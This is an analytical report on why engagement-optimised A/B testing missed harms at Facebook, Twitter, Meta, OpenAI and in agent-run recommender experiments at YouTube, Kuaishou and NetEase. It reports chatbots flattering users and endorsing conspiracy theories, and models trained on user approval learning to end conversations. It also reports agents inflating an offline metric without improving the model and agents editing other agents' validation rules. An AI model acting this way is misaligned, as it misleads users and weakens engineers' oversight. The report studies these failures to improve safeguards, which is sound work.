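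Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning toward outrage and sensationalism because such posts did well. One Polish party reportedly told the company that it had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 percent. The researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

An ordinary A/B test would have missed much of this, because people in the control group also see the angrier posts that political parties and publishers write for the new ranking.

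Facebook's data scientists found possible fixes, one of which removed the extra promotion for posts that its software predicted people would reshare in long chains. Facebook applied this fix to civic and health information in 2020. According to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend it widely if there was a material trade-off with MSI, so the target metric in effect became a guardrail for a safety improvement.

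*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) describes a similar dispute over Facebook's angry reaction. Staff had warned that giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a like could favor controversial posts. In 2019, data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity did not fall.

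The company had therefore been tolerating a harm for no measurable gain in activity. In the example above, the political post would still score 380 without the angry reactions, mostly because of its comments. Reducing the weight of comments would probably have reduced activity more, because comments were central to what Facebook wanted to increase.

Facebook replied that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before social media existed. Zuckerberg added that the company made the 2018 change knowing that people would spend less time on Facebook. He also said that advertisers don't want their ads next to angry posts. These are reasonable objections to the claims that Facebook caused polarization or deliberately made people angry for profit, but they don't address the narrower finding that the formula rewarded worse posts about news and politics.

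The case for calling the harm "measured and overruled" is stronger here than in any of the other cases. Researchers found the problem, tested a fix and took it to the chief executive, who limited the fix to protect the target metric. The evidence is limited, however, because a former employee chose which documents to leak and some record the views of individual teams.

### An outside audit of Twitter

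Twitter's ranking algorithm in 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, reposts and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. The company's A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than they did with the newest tweets first. Milli and colleagues tested whether the ranking also gave people tweets they wanted.

Researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

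This design compared two sets of tweets for the same person rather than randomly assigning people to different feeds, so differences between participants could not explain the results. Comparing the algorithm's choices with tweets from accounts people already followed also helped separate the effect of the ranking from people's own choices.

The table gives the effect of the algorithm in standard deviations, with the newest-first feed as the baseline.

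| Measure | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
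| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a typical tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than about 68 percent of the tweets in the newest-first feed, but more welcome than only about 52 percent. People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, though they liked its political tweets less.

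Twitter's ranking algorithm made readers report more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because companies test whether their rankings bring people back. But a test that rewards strong reactions can favor upsetting tweets as well as enjoyable ones.

The result is fairly robust. The researchers chose their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and all the significant results remained significant after a correction for testing 26 outcomes. The results for the tweets' content were similar when the AI model GPT-4 labeled the tweets. But the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also had to read and rate every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many of them.

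Asking people what they want solves only part of the problem. The researchers built a feed from the ten tweets each person rated highest, out of roughly 20 collected for that person. This feed had less anger and more happiness than the algorithm's. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

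The researchers kept users' ratings as the target, but when several tweets had the same rating, they chose those without hostility toward the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Twitter could have tested a similar rule on its much larger supply of tweets.

There is no public evidence that Twitter's ranking accounted for these harms, so this case best fits "never measured". The classification is uncertain because Twitter may have studied the same outcomes internally.

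### Does changing the feed reduce polarization?

People who feel worse about the other side right after reading a tweet may not become more polarized over several months. The best evidence on longer-term effects comes from experiments that Meta ran with outside academics around the 2020 US election.

Guess and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen, consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a newest-first feed for three months. People spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more political posts and more content from untrustworthy sources. Milli and colleagues report that the change had no significant effect on affective polarization (dislike of the other political side). In related experiments, neither removing reshared posts nor showing less content from like-minded sources measurably reduced polarization.

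These findings are strong evidence that a different ranking would not quickly make individual users less hostile. The studies were large, and the one on like-minded sources was precise enough to rule out effects bigger than about 0.12 standard deviations, which makes it more informative than a small test that fails to find harm.

Meta's feed experiments are weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone's feed changed. Politicians and publishers had no reason to write differently for the small share of users in an experiment. Participants had also used the old feeds for years, and three months may be too short to reverse what they had learned. Critics later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, which changed the feed that served as the control.

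The Twitter audit and the election experiments can both be right, because the ranking can select angrier tweets and worsen people's immediate reactions without changing their general political attitudes. The audit also measured whether people wanted the political tweets, and a feed that shows people things they would rather not see serves them poorly even if nobody's politics change.

### What the youth-harm cases established

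In 2026, several cases about the effects of social media on young people produced verdicts, judicial findings or settlements. The cases made internal research public, but they are not all equally strong evidence.

The most detailed account is the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which followed two trials. The first concerned whether Meta had accurately described the risks of its platforms. In March, the jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and set a penalty of $375 million. In August, a judge found that Meta had deliberately designed features to maximize engagement, that these features harmed teenagers, and that its platforms were a substantial cause of a youth mental health crisis in the state.

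The internal documents show how much Meta had measured:

- In June 2019, internal tests found that people who followed minors' accounts received recommendations for similar accounts and for photos of teenagers. The same document reported that 26 percent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek to exploit children, belonged to teens.
- A May 2020 presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time on Instagram.
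- An August 2022 presentation reported that 18.3 percent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. It also found that 7.4 percent used it late at night, when most people would be sleeping.
- A June 2023 presentation stated that engagement had an especially strong influence on how Instagram ranked content for teens.

These documents also show why a good metric for one product can be bad for another. Bing chose sessions per user because people return to a search engine that works. A teenager may open Instagram again because of a notification at midnight, and an experiment that counts sessions would count this as a gain. A company would need to measure sleep, or at least late-night use, to distinguish such sessions from ones that benefit the user.

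Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and expert witness for the state on social media algorithms, said that "very short-term experiments" were common practice at Meta. He proposed measuring value over longer periods, asking users more often what they valued, and including safety and well-being in what the algorithms optimize. The judge cited his testimony as evidence that Meta had alternatives, but it doesn't show that they would have prevented the harm, because nobody had tested them against the existing system in court.

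The evidence that Meta knew about problems is stronger than the evidence about how much harm its platforms caused. New Mexico high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36 percent more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less, but depressed teenagers may also spend more time online. Zachary Ward, an expert in health statistics, adjusted for other factors in the survey and estimated that 21 percent of young people with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. He couldn't adjust for factors the survey missed, and his estimate covers all social media, not just Meta's.

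Three of Meta's experts testified that research had not definitively shown that social media causes mental health problems. The judge considered their approach too restrictive and relied on the evidence as a whole, including population trends, experiments in which people reduced their use, and the experience of doctors and schools. The judge also accepted that many factors affect mental health, that social media has benefits, and that other companies share responsibility. A court can reasonably conclude that a product contributes substantially to a harm without knowing the effect's size as precisely as an A/B test would require.

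A narrower case in Los Angeles concerned harm to one young woman. According to Scientific American, a jury found in March that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and had failed to warn users of the risks, and it awarded $6 million. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge upheld the verdict in June, and AP (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July.

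School districts suing Meta allege that it stopped a 2020 study called Project Mercury after getting unwelcome results, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). According to internal documents, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta disputes the districts' claims and says the study's method was flawed, as KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege* notes.

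Both sides could be partly right about the study. Asking people to stop using Facebook tests its effects more directly than comparing heavy and light users. But participants know they have stopped, and some may report feeling better because they expect to. A company concerned about this could run a longer study and measure sleep or other behavior as well as mood. If Meta instead ended the research because of its findings, as the districts allege, then it clearly disregarded a harm it had measured.

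In the largest case, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, a week after a federal trial began, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The states had alleged that Meta designed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications to exploit teenagers' vulnerabilities, according to Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026). The settlement did not establish whether the allegations were true, and it still needed the judge's approval when state attorneys general announced it.

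Its terms are nevertheless useful examples of constraints imposed from outside a company. Meta agreed to a hard cap on young people's daily use, no push notifications during school hours on weekdays, and limits on features such as like counts. An algorithm can't relax these limits to increase engagement, and they apply even if no experiment has detected harm. But they restrict only the features they name, and Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's teen social media settlement* reports that infinite scroll is not among them. It also reports that about $5 billion of the payment depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. That condition addresses a problem that no company can solve with its own guardrails, because teenagers who reach a limit on one app can open another.

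## Failures in chatbots tuned on user approval

Search engines and social feeds mostly infer what people like from clicks and viewing time. A chatbot's developer can ask users directly, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and train the next version to earn more approval. The main danger is sycophancy, in which a model sacrifices accuracy to flatter people or agree with them.

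### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28 because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

In the last stage of training, the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

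OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave its reward signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.80 and a flattering one 0.76, while predicted approval is 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.7 for the flattering one. If approval has a weight of 0.15, the honest answer wins by 0.875 to 0.865. If a second change has the same effect as raising that weight to 0.30, the flattering answer wins by 0.97 to 0.95. The honest answer still wins with either change alone, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

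OpenAI then put the model through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked with the model | Some felt that its behavior was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions, according to The New York Times |
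| Small A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it |

None of these checks tested specifically for sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to model behavior, discourages it. The company had to choose between favorable numbers and a few testers' impressions. It launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a rollback the next day.

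### Why the A/B test missed the fault

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But a longer test might also have missed the sycophancy, because people can remain satisfied with answers that harm them or someone else.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared how people reacted to sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI advice about personal conflicts. The sycophantic advice reduced people's willingness to repair the conflict by 28 percent in a study of hypothetical chats and by 10 percent in one with live chats. Yet people rated the sycophantic answers higher, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. An A/B test based on ratings and return visits would therefore have favored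 the more harmful model, and it would have collected no data on the other person in the conflict.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real conversations. The study used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. The study also found users who had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Most of them still believed the theories, so they had little reason to give a thumbs-down.

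Severe harm is also too rare for a small test to detect. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if the company were measuring this rate, an A/B test would need about 570,000 users per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new model had raised it by a fifth.

The April test also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which had already helped to train the model.

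### Overruled testers and a missing metric

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. Four employees said that users in an A/B test preferred the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

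Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH prolonged conversations too readily and validated users in over-the-top language. Staff created a Slack channel to discuss the problem, but the company gave more weight to the performance metrics and launched HH. Users quickly complained. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the idea had potential.

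OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company aims to help users "thrive and reach their goals", and that return visits show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Bing adopted sessions per user for the same reason. The argument is reasonable when someone returns for help with a spreadsheet, but much weaker when they return because the chatbot keeps confirming a delusion.

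Of the three causes that explain the search and social media failures, "never measured" best fits this case. OpenAI also overruled a warning, but that warning consisted of expert impressions, not measurements like Facebook's. OpenAI could have measured sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and that OpenAI's own tests were still in development.

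OpenAI rolled back to its March version because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. Chief executive Sam Altman had also described the March version as too sycophantic. A guardrail that limited only the change from the current version would have allowed the sycophancy already in that version.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The April update can't explain most of these cases because it was available for only a few days. The reporting also can't establish how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot.

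OpenAI had some earlier evidence about heavy use and emotional dependence. With researchers at MIT, it surveyed over 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely or distressed people use chatbots more. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and OpenAI didn't pursue the idea until months later.

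### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of training on live user reactions, in this case the hearts that people can add to replies from Meta's AI chatbot. Only about 0.1 percent of replies get one. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave them more often were more likely to be active a week or two later, although people who already like a chatbot would probably both give more hearts and keep using it.

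They trained a model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the live results. They then trained three new versions, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and changing only the weight on predicted hearts. Each version received at least a million prompts in a live test.

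| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models trained on hearts learned to end conversations, as the "bye" column shows. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. These models also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one exchange, a user typed gibberish several times and the most heavily trained version kept saying goodbye.

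Because hearts are so rare, a large percentage gain in them can come with a much larger change in users' overall experience. Per million replies, the higher weight raised hearts from about 1,000 to 1,280. At the reported rates, it also increased the number of replies containing "bye" by nearly 21,000, about 74 for every extra heart.

The 28 percent gain is clearly too large to be chance, but the 9.7 percent gain is less certain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 18.7 percent, calculated as if every prompt were independent. But the test randomized users, and one user can send many prompts. Accounting for this would probably widen the interval, which might then include zero.

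Han and colleagues say the trained models maintain helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16 percent fall in the helpfulness score. The safety score also fell for both models. Part of the fall in helpfulness could reflect a real difference between what ordinary users prefer and what the expert annotators whose preferences trained the helpfulness model prefer, but no reasonable user wants a chatbot that says goodbye at random.

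The researchers propose replacing a weighted rule with one closer to a veto, which would reward predicted hearts only when a reply is also helpful enough.

### How much to trust user feedback

The best argument for user feedback is that the alternatives also miss problems. Expert annotators follow guidelines that a company wrote, and their priorities may differ from users'. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In April 2025, the formal checks missed a fault that public complaints exposed within days.

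People don't always prefer more flattery, either. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices about matters such as investments and charitable giving, some with a chatbot's advice. People found a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred sycophancy, but they compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one. Both findings could be right if people like some validation but tire of too much. User feedback would then discourage extreme flattery while still rewarding a moderate amount.

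The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning. Its advice still moved people away from their initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations on average, although 82 percent of the experts surveyed had expected the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the useful information the chatbot also gave people, and its users were more accurate on questions with a correct answer. This is good evidence that typical AI advice doesn't entrench most people's views in short, one-off decisions, but it is much weaker evidence about someone in distress who talks to a chatbot for hours every day.

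User feedback also has a bias that more data won't remove. Meta's model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Ratings are most trustworthy when users can check the answer, as with code that fails to run, and least trustworthy when users ask whether a partner is to blame for an argument or whether a business idea is brilliant. Developers can reasonably use thumbs-down ratings to find faults, but they should give approval little weight when training a model for personal advice, and a good rating should never offset a failed sycophancy test.

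### What can now block a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI said problems with hallucination (stating false information as fact), deception, reliability and personality could block a launch. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to act on testers' impressions or imperfect proxy measurements even when A/B results look good. Later in 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that standard safety testing for future models would cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis or mania.

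OpenAI also changed its training for GPT-5, scoring the model's answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

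The live results are convincing evidence that the behavior OpenAI measured improved. However, a model can learn to avoid what a grader recognizes as sycophancy without becoming more honest. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the reduction in obvious flattery but warns that training against it could eventually make sycophancy harder for users to notice.

Commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That goal recreates the conflict between getting users to return and giving cautious answers, though it doesn't mean that OpenAI relaxed its tests.

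### Has the problem become smaller?

Evidence from 2026 doesn't show a steady decline in sycophancy across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models. Average sycophancy scores rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for 3.0, which was not significantly different from the score for 2.0.

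Tests of single answers may also miss sycophancy that develops during a conversation. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to play a user who keeps pressing for a preferred answer over five messages. It scored honesty and emotional support separately, so a model could acknowledge someone's distress without losing points for sycophancy. The eight widely used models it tested tended to give in under sustained pressure, but they became cold or dismissive when instructed to prioritize accuracy. The researchers designed the 500 scenarios to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often these problems occur in ordinary use.

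Because of this trade-off, a company that sets a guardrail on sycophancy would also need one for appropriate support. If it measures only whether its model pushes back on users, it could release a model that corrects a grieving person's factual errors but ignores their grief.

Evidence on emotional dependence is thinner. OpenAI reported that an October 2025 update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced inadequate responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of emotional reliance among users under 18. These tests score the chatbot's replies to difficult prompts, so they can't show whether people have become less dependent.

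Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations, but only at Anthropic and only through late 2025. Among conversations users submitted with feedback, the share with a moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, values or actions appeared to rise over the year, especially after May. Changes in who gave feedback or growing trust in AI could explain the trend. A company could investigate dependence more directly by randomly giving some consenting users a less validating version of its chatbot for several months, then comparing the groups' sleep, relationships and ability to make decisions without the chatbot.

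## AI agents that propose, run and judge experiments

In the failures described so far, people chose which changes to test and decided what the results meant. By 2026, several large platforms had handed much of that work to AI agents, which are language models that can write code, start training jobs, read the results and plan the next step. An agent can test far more changes than an engineer can, so a weak guardrail has many more chances to fail.

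### Who controls each step

YouTube's agents do almost everything between the first idea and the final review. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that rewrites ranking models and another that tests the most promising models on live users. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has described two systems. In *AgentX*, agents work across the whole experiment cycle, but people review ideas and create the live tests. In *A/B Agent*, which tunes shopping recommendations, people step in only when they see a risk to the system.

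At other companies, engineers control the live tests. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a system at the games company NetEase that works by itself only until the end of offline testing, where software scores a new model on recorded data. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents at Meta that improve the suggestions people see when they tap a search bar.

| System | Who proposes changes | Who starts live tests | Where the guardrail sits | Who has the final say |
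|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Agents, from an engineer's initial idea | An agent | In the agent's prompt | Engineers, who review the results |
| AgentX | Agents, with human review | A person creates the test and an agent configures it | In a weighted score, with a hard block for severe losses | Reviewers, who can approve exceptions |
| A/B Agent | An agent | An agent, after a safety review | In a weighted score | The agent on benefits, people on system risks |
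| AutoLR | Agents | Engineers | In fixed code that checks offline results | A human launch review |
| MLE Agents | Agents, with direction from engineers | Engineers | In the final live test | Engineers |

Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes a similar division of work for advertising models. The agent proposes hypotheses and runs training jobs for days or weeks, while engineers approve its plans and computing budget. Meta reports that three engineers produced launch proposals for eight models, work that used to take two engineers per model, and that average model accuracy doubled over the baseline across six models. Neither figure measures whether users or advertisers were better off. In the post, "guardrails" means limits on how the agent operates, not limits on harm to users.

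### How YouTube's two agents work

YouTube's offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs and score the results. When it changes a model's training method or structure, the results are easy to compare because the model still predicts the same thing, so a lower error is better.

The agent can also rewrite the reward, the formula that defines what the ranking model is trained to maximize. It searches user logs for signals that correlate with engagement, and might find that people watch shared videos for longer. It then writes a new formula and trains a model on it. The agent can't use prediction error to tell which reward is better, because predicting only clicks is easier than predicting both clicks and satisfaction. It instead uses proxy metrics, such as how closely the model's predictions match which videos people watch for a long time.

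The online agent ranks all the candidates once a day. It assigns live traffic to the best ones, collects the results and ends tests that no longer look promising. Both agents read and add to a shared journal of past experiments. Engineers only have to supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics.

The system runs about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten by hand, though Wang and colleagues don't separate live tests from offline ones. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months.

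Individual gains were small but sometimes very clear. One new reward raised the main metric for its part of YouTube by 0.17 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.22). That is more than seven standard errors above zero, too far to be luck even among thousands of tests. The same change raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05 percent, or about 3.3 standard errors. If 100 changes with no effect went to live tests each week for six months, one or two would show a gain that clear by chance.

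The agent also tuned four settings of an existing reward using live tests alone. In two weeks it found a combination that improved both metrics, which engineers had failed to do in several months. However, without an offline filter, every bad setting it tried reached real users.

### Guardrails in a prompt and in code

YouTube writes its guardrail into the online agent's prompt as an instruction to keep a certain metric from rising by more than 1 percent. The prompt also includes instructions on what to maximize and how to format the answer.

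A language model can overlook or misread such a line. Wang and colleagues found that an agent given the entire codebase began to invent details once its input reached about 400,000 tokens (word fragments), so they split the work among specialized roles. They don't report how often the agent obeyed the guardrail. The line also leaves out how to treat uncertainty. If the metric rises by an estimated 0.8 percent, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 1.4 percent, the agent could reasonably accept or reject the change.

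At NetEase, fixed code makes this decision. A candidate passes only if, for every protected metric k,

qₖ × (new value − current value) ≥ −εₖ

where qₖ is +1 if higher is better and −1 if lower is better, and εₖ is the loss that engineers allow. This is a veto rule. Agents can argue for a proposal, but their arguments don't enter the formula.

Code has weaknesses too. It checks only the metrics on its list, and NetEase applies it only to offline results. In *RecEvolve*, Pan, Rungta and colleagues (2026) report that changes that improve every offline metric at Google often involve trade-offs in live tests. NetEase's formula also doesn't account for random measurement error. And code can't detect when a metric improves but the model doesn't. In one session at Google, agents inflated an offline metric without improving the model, and people had to notice and reverse the change.

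Kuaishou restricts its agents through both code and prompts. Its software rejects changes to any parameter that isn't on an approved list, and releases new settings to a small group first. In offline model research, ordinary code copies results from training logs and counts the votes of expert agents, so that a language model can't invent these numbers. But the rule that only a person may create a live test is in an agent's prompt, so it depends on the agent following instructions unless Kuaishou's testing platform also enforces it.

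Prompts are also easier for a system to rewrite. *AgentX* describes agents that diagnose failures in past sessions and edit other agents' instructions, including their validation rules. Kuaishou changes one agent at a time and accepts an edit only if the edited agent scores better on repeated tasks and its instructions keep the human-review requirements. In its one production use, this process raised an idea-generating agent's score from 75 to 98 percent. The human-review condition is essential because an agent that skips a check may well finish more tasks.

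Language models are best used to suggest changes and explain results, while code enforces any limit that engineers can write as a number. A prompt is still useful for warnings that nobody has written as a formula, but a guardrail shouldn't depend on a prompt alone.

### What happened to AgentX's 374 ideas

Over three weeks, Kuaishou's agents produced 374 ideas for its main video feed and its local services business. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 reached live tests and 10 were fit for full release.

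Few of the rejections concerned harm. About 65 percent of the 268 rejected ideas needed a parameter that another experiment was using or that was otherwise unavailable. Another 14.5 percent needed data that the live system didn't have. About 20 ideas broke a hard rule or exceeded what the agents could do, and only about three were rejected for a weak hypothesis, a risk to a guardrail or a likely null result. The review mainly checked whether a test was possible. It left most of the harm to be detected in the 100 live tests, 90 of which gave some users a change that wasn't good enough to release.

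Kuaishou judges these tests with a weighted score of long-term value. Reviewers can approve an exception if a change brings a large benefit but causes a moderate loss on a guardrail metric.

Eight of the ten successful changes were in the main feed, where they raised the time people spent in the app by a cumulative 0.561 percent. If that figure is the sum of the winning estimates, the winner's curse probably inflates it. The other two were in local services and brought in over 100 million yuan in annualized revenue. Engineers' ideas succeeded 5.1 percent of the time, compared with 2.7 percent for the agents' ideas. But each agent worker ran about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer, and produced 3.7 times as much additional app time per week.

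Kuaishou's other system uses a different weighted rule. *A/B Agent* scores each live test as

score = Σ wⱼρⱼΔⱼ − λ Σ wₖ max(0, −ρₖΔₖ)

The first sum covers the target metrics and the second covers the guardrail metrics. Δ is the measured change, w is the metric's weight, ρ is the confidence in the measurement, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the penalty for guardrail losses.

Suppose sales rise by 3 percent and a guardrail metric falls by 1.2 percent, with the weights and λ all equal to 1. If both measurements are certain, the score is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8. If confidence in the guardrail measurement is 0.25, the penalty shrinks to 0.3 and the score rises to 2.7, so a noisy guardrail protects users less. Under Meta's expected Bayesian loss, by contrast, noise counts against a launch.

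In the live test, each of the five strategies ran for only one or two days on 10 percent of traffic. The first appeared to lower sales from live video by 1.2 percent (interval −2.6 to 0.1), and the fifth appeared to raise them by 0.8 percent (interval −0.4 to 2.1). All the guardrail intervals for both strategies include zero, so the apparent recovery could be luck. The fifth strategy also raised overall sales by about 2 percentage points more than a human expert's strategy did, but that difference is only about 1.1 standard errors.

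### The KEEP ratchet

AutoLR's guardrails were in fixed code, but a flaw that Zhang and colleagues call the "KEEP ratchet" could still make a series of lucky results look like progress.

When a candidate passes the guardrails, the code compares its offline score with that of the current baseline. If the score is higher by at least a set threshold, the code adds the change to the baseline. It saves near misses for later and discards the rest. Records of past thresholds are incomplete, so Zhang and colleagues use 0.001 as a common reference.

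The ratchet starts when a useless or harmful change gets a lucky score. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. The baseline has a true score of 0.7000. An agent proposes a change that would lower it by 0.0002.
2. Model training involves chance, and this run is lucky. The measured score is 0.7011, an apparent gain of 0.0011.
3. The gain exceeds 0.001, so the code keeps the change. The recorded score is now 0.7011, but the true score is 0.6998.
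4. An agent then finds a real improvement of 0.0015. Its score would typically be 0.7013, which is only 0.0002 above the recorded baseline, so the code doesn't keep it.
5. Eventually another lucky run passes the threshold, and the recorded score rises again.

The baseline changes only when a candidate appears to beat it, so the recorded score never falls. Remeasuring the baseline before each comparison would give the real improvement in step 4 a fair chance, but the harmful change from step 1 would stay in the code. Pan and colleagues describe a loop at Google with the same weakness, since each winning measurement becomes the score the next candidate must beat.

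AutoLR's records cover 1,586 completed evaluations in two feeds. The code kept about 70 candidates, 3.8 percent in one feed and 5.0 percent in the other. The middle half of all measured changes spanned about 0.0012, slightly more than the threshold. That spread mixes real differences between candidates with random variation, and NetEase didn't keep the repeat measurements needed to separate them. If random variation alone had a standard deviation of 0.0006, a useless change would pass the threshold 4.8 percent of the time, which is close to the rates at which the code kept candidates. The offline records therefore aren't enough to determine how many of the 70 were real improvements.

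The software already had a remedy. If it had an estimate σ of the random variation between repeated runs, it would use

threshold = max(0.001, λσ)

where λ is a multiplier that engineers choose. With σ at 0.0006 and λ at 3, the threshold would be 0.0018, and a useless change would pass only about once in 740 tries. But NetEase had disabled the noise measurement. Without an estimate of σ, the code simply went back to 0.001 and continued to keep changes.

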